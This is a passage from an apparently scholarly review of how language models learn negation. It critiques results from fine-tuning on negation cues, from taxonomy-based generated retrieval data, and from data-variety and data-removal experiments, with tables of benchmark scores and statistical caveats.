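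Some of the gains look larger than they are because Tan and Blanco report them as percentages of the original score. RoBERTa's 258 percent improvement on NMoNLI is a rise from 12 to 43 correct answers out of 200, when guessing would give about 100. Qwen's 12.5 percent improvement on NeQA is a rise from 16 to 18 correct answers out of 100, compared with an expected 50 from guessing. On NevIR, the larger Llama model's gain is statistically significant, but it raised the model's score only from slightly below chance to slightly above.

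With 100 questions, a score of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the order of the three types on NeQA could easily change with another 100 questions. Tan and Blanco tested for significance only against the models without further training, not between types of cue. Their claim that training on any type of negation tends to help therefore has better support than their claim that affixal negation helps most.

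### Common cues, rare cues and six of each

Tan and Blanco divided the cues in CondaQA into four groups by frequency, which allows a more detailed test of the coverage explanation. The table shows accuracy before and after affixal training.

| Cues | RoBERTa-large, before | RoBERTa-large, after | Llama 3.2 (3B), before | Llama 3.2 (3B), after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent quarter | 55.3% | 68.7% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
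| Second quarter | 52.0% | 67.4% | 58.3% | 59.1% |
| Third quarter | 48.6% | 66.6% | 58.2% | 56.4% |
| Rarest quarter | 51.4% | 62.1% | 54.6% | 53.3% |

RoBERTa gained most on the third quarter of the cues (18 points) and least on the rarest quarter (10.7 points). Tan and Blanco explain that models already handle the most common cues better, while the rarest cues hardly appear in the extra training. This fits the coverage explanation, although a cue "appears" in this training only as the reason for a label. Llama doesn't fit the pattern. It improved slightly on the more common half of the cues and got slightly worse on the rarer half.

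The losses may be due to chance. For the rarest quarter, the percentage of questions answered correctly in all four versions of the passage is always a multiple of 2, which suggests that there are about 50 questions and, with four versions of each passage, about 200 answers. Llama's drop of 1.3 points would then be a difference of two or three answers.

The affixal set has 167 cues and the single-word set has only 36, so affixal training might work better because it covers more cues. To test this in a separate experiment, Tan and Blanco used only the six most frequent cues of each type, with 10,476 examples per cue, or 62,856 per type. The table shows accuracy on CondaQA.

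| Model | No further training | Six affixal cues | Six single-word cues | Six multi-word cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 46.8% | 47.9% | 44.3% | 46.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1% | 66.4% | 66.1% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 48.6% | 52.3% | 49.3% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 58.9% | 59.6% | 55.6% | 59.5% |

Affixal cues still came first for every model, so the number of distinct cues can't fully explain their advantage. But for three of the four models, the lead over the next-best type was only 0.1 to 0.3 points. On NeQA, affixal training led by three questions for BERT and by one for RoBERTa and the smaller Llama model, but had no lead for the larger Llama model.

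A lead of 0.3 points is about 22 answers on CondaQA's 7,240 test items, which is almost certainly too few to be statistically significant. Tan and Blanco use McNemar's test, which considers only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. A difference of 22 would be significant only if there were fewer than about 125 such items, and two separately trained models with scores near 66 percent almost certainly have more.

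The experiment also shows that the number of examples mattered little for most models. The six-cue sets are about a ninth of the size of the full ones, yet RoBERTa did better with six single-word cues (66.1 percent) than with the full single-word set (65.2 percent), and the smaller Llama model did better with six affixal cues (52.3 percent) than with all 167 (50.1 percent). Only BERT clearly benefited from the larger sets. For the other models, six evenly represented cues were about as useful as a larger set with cues in their natural proportions, except that the six single-word cues harmed the larger Llama model.

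### How much of the gain comes from negation?

Further training on Wikipedia might improve a model even if it doesn't involve negation. To rule this out, Tan and Blanco trained copies of the models on the same number of examples, using only affirmative sentences. The task was ordinary next-sentence prediction, in which the model is given two sentences and predicts whether they are consecutive.

| Model | CondaQA, no further training | CondaQA, ordinary training | CondaQA, affixal training | NeQA, no further training | NeQA, ordinary training | NeQA, affixal training |
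|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 46.8% | 46.0% | 50.1% | 70% | 23% | 83% |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 42% | 37% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 48.6% | 32.3% | 50.1% | 38% | 31% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 58.9% | 51.8% | 59.6% | 63% | 67% | 70% |

Tan and Blanco conclude that ordinary training does not improve performance and substantially harms it. This holds for most of the table, but not for RoBERTa on CondaQA, the model and test with by far the largest gain. Ordinary training raised RoBERTa's score there by 9.8 points, although the second sentences contained no negation cues from their list. That is about 70 percent of the gain from affixal training and almost 90 percent of the gain from single-word training. Ordinary training also improved the larger Llama model's result on NeQA, by four questions.

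RoBERTa may have gained because the task was new to it. BERT's original training included next-sentence prediction, and RoBERTa's did not.

RoBERTa's starting score may also be too low. Tan and Blanco report 54.1 percent without further training, the same score as Ravichander and colleagues, but Rezaei and Blanco measured 64.9 percent for the same model on the same test. From a starting score of 64.9 percent, affixal training would add 3.1 points, single-word training would add 0.3 and ordinary training would subtract 1. The scores may differ by almost 11 points because fine-tuning a large model on CondaQA's 5,832 training questions is unstable, with some runs going much better than others. BERT's measurements differ by only 1.7 points, but that is still more than BERT gains from single-word training.

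The published scores come without any measure of the variation between runs, so some of RoBERTa's improvement may be due to chance. Several runs with different random starting points would show how much.

The control is also weak because it changes both the text and the task. If ordinary training does worse, the cause could be the missing negations or the different task. A closer control would use the same input sentences as the affixal set and have the model predict something unrelated to negation, such as whether the next sentence contains a number. Any remaining advantage for polarity prediction would then have to come from the negation labels.

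The choice of task matters, since Rezaei and Blanco got different results from two tasks based on the same sentences. The confidence-based training by Yoon and colleagues also worked by changing the model's training target.

### Training data built from a taxonomy

To address coverage, Petcu and colleagues listed the kinds of negation that logicians and linguists distinguish, including verbal, affixal and implied negation, exceptions ("all except") and negated quantities. They then had GPT-4o mini generate search queries and documents for each kind. Existing search datasets cover these kinds much less evenly. Of 225 pairs from NevIR, a classifier assigned 79 to ordinary sentence negation, 54 to affixal negation and 44 to implied negation, while 31 contained no negation and only 17 belonged to the remaining types. In another dataset, ExcluIR, more than 81 percent of the pairs were about exclusion.

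They then trained three search models on NevIR's own training data (1,896 examples), on the generated data (2,114) or on a mixture of the two (2,005). Because the sets are similar in size, this comes closer than most experiments to varying the types of negation while holding the amount of data fixed. The table shows results on NevIR, where a model must rank the right document first for both queries in a pair. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The last column shows performance on ordinary searches, which don't focus on negation, as the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document.

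| Model | Training data | NevIR, 1 epoch | NevIR, 6 epochs | NevIR, 20 epochs | Ordinary searches, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERT | NevIR | 21% | 24% | 45% | 0.34 |
| | generated | 23% | 33% | 36% | 0.31 |
| | mixed | 23% | 40% | 48% | 0.31 |
| MultiQA | NevIR | 12% | 51% | 52% | 0.06 |
| | generated | 34% | 38% | 40% | 0.03 |
| | mixed | 36% | 52% | 50% | 0.01 |
| Mistral (7B) | NevIR | 70% | 78% | 78% | 0.60 |
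| | generated | 58% | 58% | 58% | 0.55 |
| | mixed | 72% | 78% | 78% | 0.54 |

The two smaller models improved sooner with the mixture. ColBERT reached 40 percent after six epochs, when the copy trained on NevIR was still at 24. After 20 epochs, the mixture was 3 points ahead of NevIR for ColBERT, 2 points behind for MultiQA and level for Mistral. The generated data alone finished last each time. Broader coverage therefore didn't make the final result much better, and all three models ended up slightly worse at ordinary searches with the mixture than with NevIR's data.

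The test favours NevIR's own training data because the questions are in the same style. It also contains few of the rarer types that the generated data were meant to cover, so any benefit for those types would hardly appear in the score. The quality of the generated examples is also a limitation, since people who tried the task on them ranked the documents correctly for only about 66 percent of the pairs.

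Another comparison in the same study suggests a cause outside the training data. Models that compare the words of the query directly with the words of the document generally handled negation well, while models that reduce each text to a single list of numbers and compare the lists mostly did badly. ColBERT belongs to the first group and coCondenser to the second, although both build on BERT, have 110 million parameters and were trained to search on MS MARCO. Lack of coverage in MS MARCO therefore cannot explain why ColBERT succeeds and coCondenser fails. Petcu and colleagues conclude that the training data may not be the only factor and that the model's design and training task also play a large part.

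### The same number of examples in more varied contexts

None of these experiments isolates context diversity, which is half of the explanation that Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki proposed for NegVerse. To isolate it, researchers would need to train two copies of a model on the same number of examples of the same cue, using varied contexts for one copy and repetitive contexts for the other, and test whether each copy understands the cue. No such experiment on negation appears to have been published. Fine-tuning on "This is not a Dataset" came close, but it varied the cues and facts rather than the contexts of one cue.

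In the closest equivalent, *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied a different rare construction, in which "a" unexpectedly goes with a plural, as in "a beautiful five days". They trained small models from scratch on a collection of about 100 million words containing 2,448 such phrases. For each new phrase, a model had to prefer the correct form to four faulty ones, such as "a five beautiful days", so guessing would succeed 6.25 percent of the time. Models trained on the full collection scored about 70 percent.

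To test variety, Misra and Mahowald divided the phrases into two halves of 1,224. One half contained many different adjectives, numbers and nouns, and the other repeated a smaller selection. They trained models on each half and scored new phrases as follows:

score = (1/length) × log(probability from the model / probability from word frequencies alone)

A high score means that the model assigns the phrase a much higher probability than its individual words would suggest. Models trained on the varied half gave new phrases higher scores. This was also true when only the adjectives or only the nouns varied, but varying the numbers made little difference. Both halves had the same number of examples, so the difference must come from the variety of the words or from something that goes with it, such as the particular words in each half.

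Variety can also mean different sentence structures. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) count the different structures that a given type of phrase has in the training data. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one noun phrase structure, and "a cat on a mat" counts as another. They varied this number in artificial datasets and found that models trained on more structures were better at understanding new combinations. By this measure, a thousand sentences with "did not" before a thousand different verbs have little variety, and adding sentences with "not all", "not even" and "not for the first time" would increase it.

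In experiments on other tasks, a fixed amount of training data was usually more useful when it was more varied. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) reports that a larger number of different instructions helped models more than additional examples of each instruction. *Why Can't Discourse Parsing Generalize?* (2023) compared three training sets of about the same size for programs that analyse how the parts of a text relate to each other. The set with six genres worked best on unfamiliar text, even though it had the least data per genre.

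More variety does not always help. *Facts in Stats* (2025) varied the number of sentence templates in which a fact appeared. Models took longer to learn a fact that appeared in many templates because they had to separate it from more kinds of surrounding text. After about 3,000 training steps, medium variety gave the best results, and high variety helped only with longer training. This suggests that a few examples in very different contexts could be a poor way for a model to learn a rare cue such as "uncarved".

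The benefit can also depend on what researchers measure. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on 100,000 words of data from varying numbers of children. Models trained on data from more children predicted new text better, but their scores on a grammar test rose by an estimated 0.2 percentage points for each unit increase in the logarithm of the number of children. With 250,000 words, the estimate was 0.6 points. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

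### Removing examples from the training data

Researchers can also test coverage by removing examples from the training data. A model that needs direct examples of a form should fail without them. Misra and Mahowald removed all 2,448 phrases they had found like "a beautiful five days", and accuracy fell from about 70 to 47 percent, still far above chance. The models had learned part of the pattern from more common phrases. When the researchers also removed expressions such as "a few days" and sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go", models assigned lower probabilities to the unseen phrases. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text had a smaller effect.

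*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports similar results for many constructions. Small models trained without direct examples of a construction usually did only slightly worse on it, so they must have learned from related sentences.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tried to find those related sentences. They trained small models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested 15 grammatical patterns, including sentence negation, where "not" allows words such as "ever". For each pattern, they estimated how much each training sentence had contributed to the model's preference for the correct form, and set aside the sentences that contained the pattern. They then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5 percent of the text, and retrained the model.

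Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency did, for all 15 patterns. The additional loss ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. The influential sentences often shared part of the pattern's structure. The sentences that influenced sentence negation also overlapped with those that influenced sentences beginning with "there is", and Dai and colleagues suggest that both groups involve negation. They chose the influential sentences and measured the loss using the same kind of artificial test sentence, so the effect on ordinary language may be smaller.

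An older study, *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (2021), suggests that models share what they learn between negative words. It examined nine contexts that permit words such as "any" and "ever", and counted how many examples of each a model needed to reach 95 percent of its final accuracy. The rarer contexts needed fewer examples, which the paper attributes to knowledge carried over from the other contexts. But the result would look the same if the model mastered all nine at about the same point in training because its English was improving in general, since it would have seen fewer examples of the rarer contexts by then.

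All these removal experiments test grammar rather than meaning. A model can learn that "not" permits "ever" and still answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The experiments do show that counting direct examples can underestimate how much relevant training data a model has. If "uncarved" appears only 11 times in the data, the model can also learn from "carved", "unable" and many sentences about wood and stone.

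The same method could test whether seeing a negation in more varied contexts helps a model learn it. Researchers could remove every sentence with a fairly rare cue such as "devoid of" from a small training collection, then put back 1,000 sentences with varied subjects and structures for one model and 1,000 that all resemble "The room was devoid of furniture" for another. A third model could get 100 varied sentences, to separate the effect of variety from that of number. Researchers would then ask each model what follows from new sentences, for example whether a speech devoid of humour contained any jokes. Each version would need several training runs because a single run can be misleading, as RoBERTa's two starting scores suggest.
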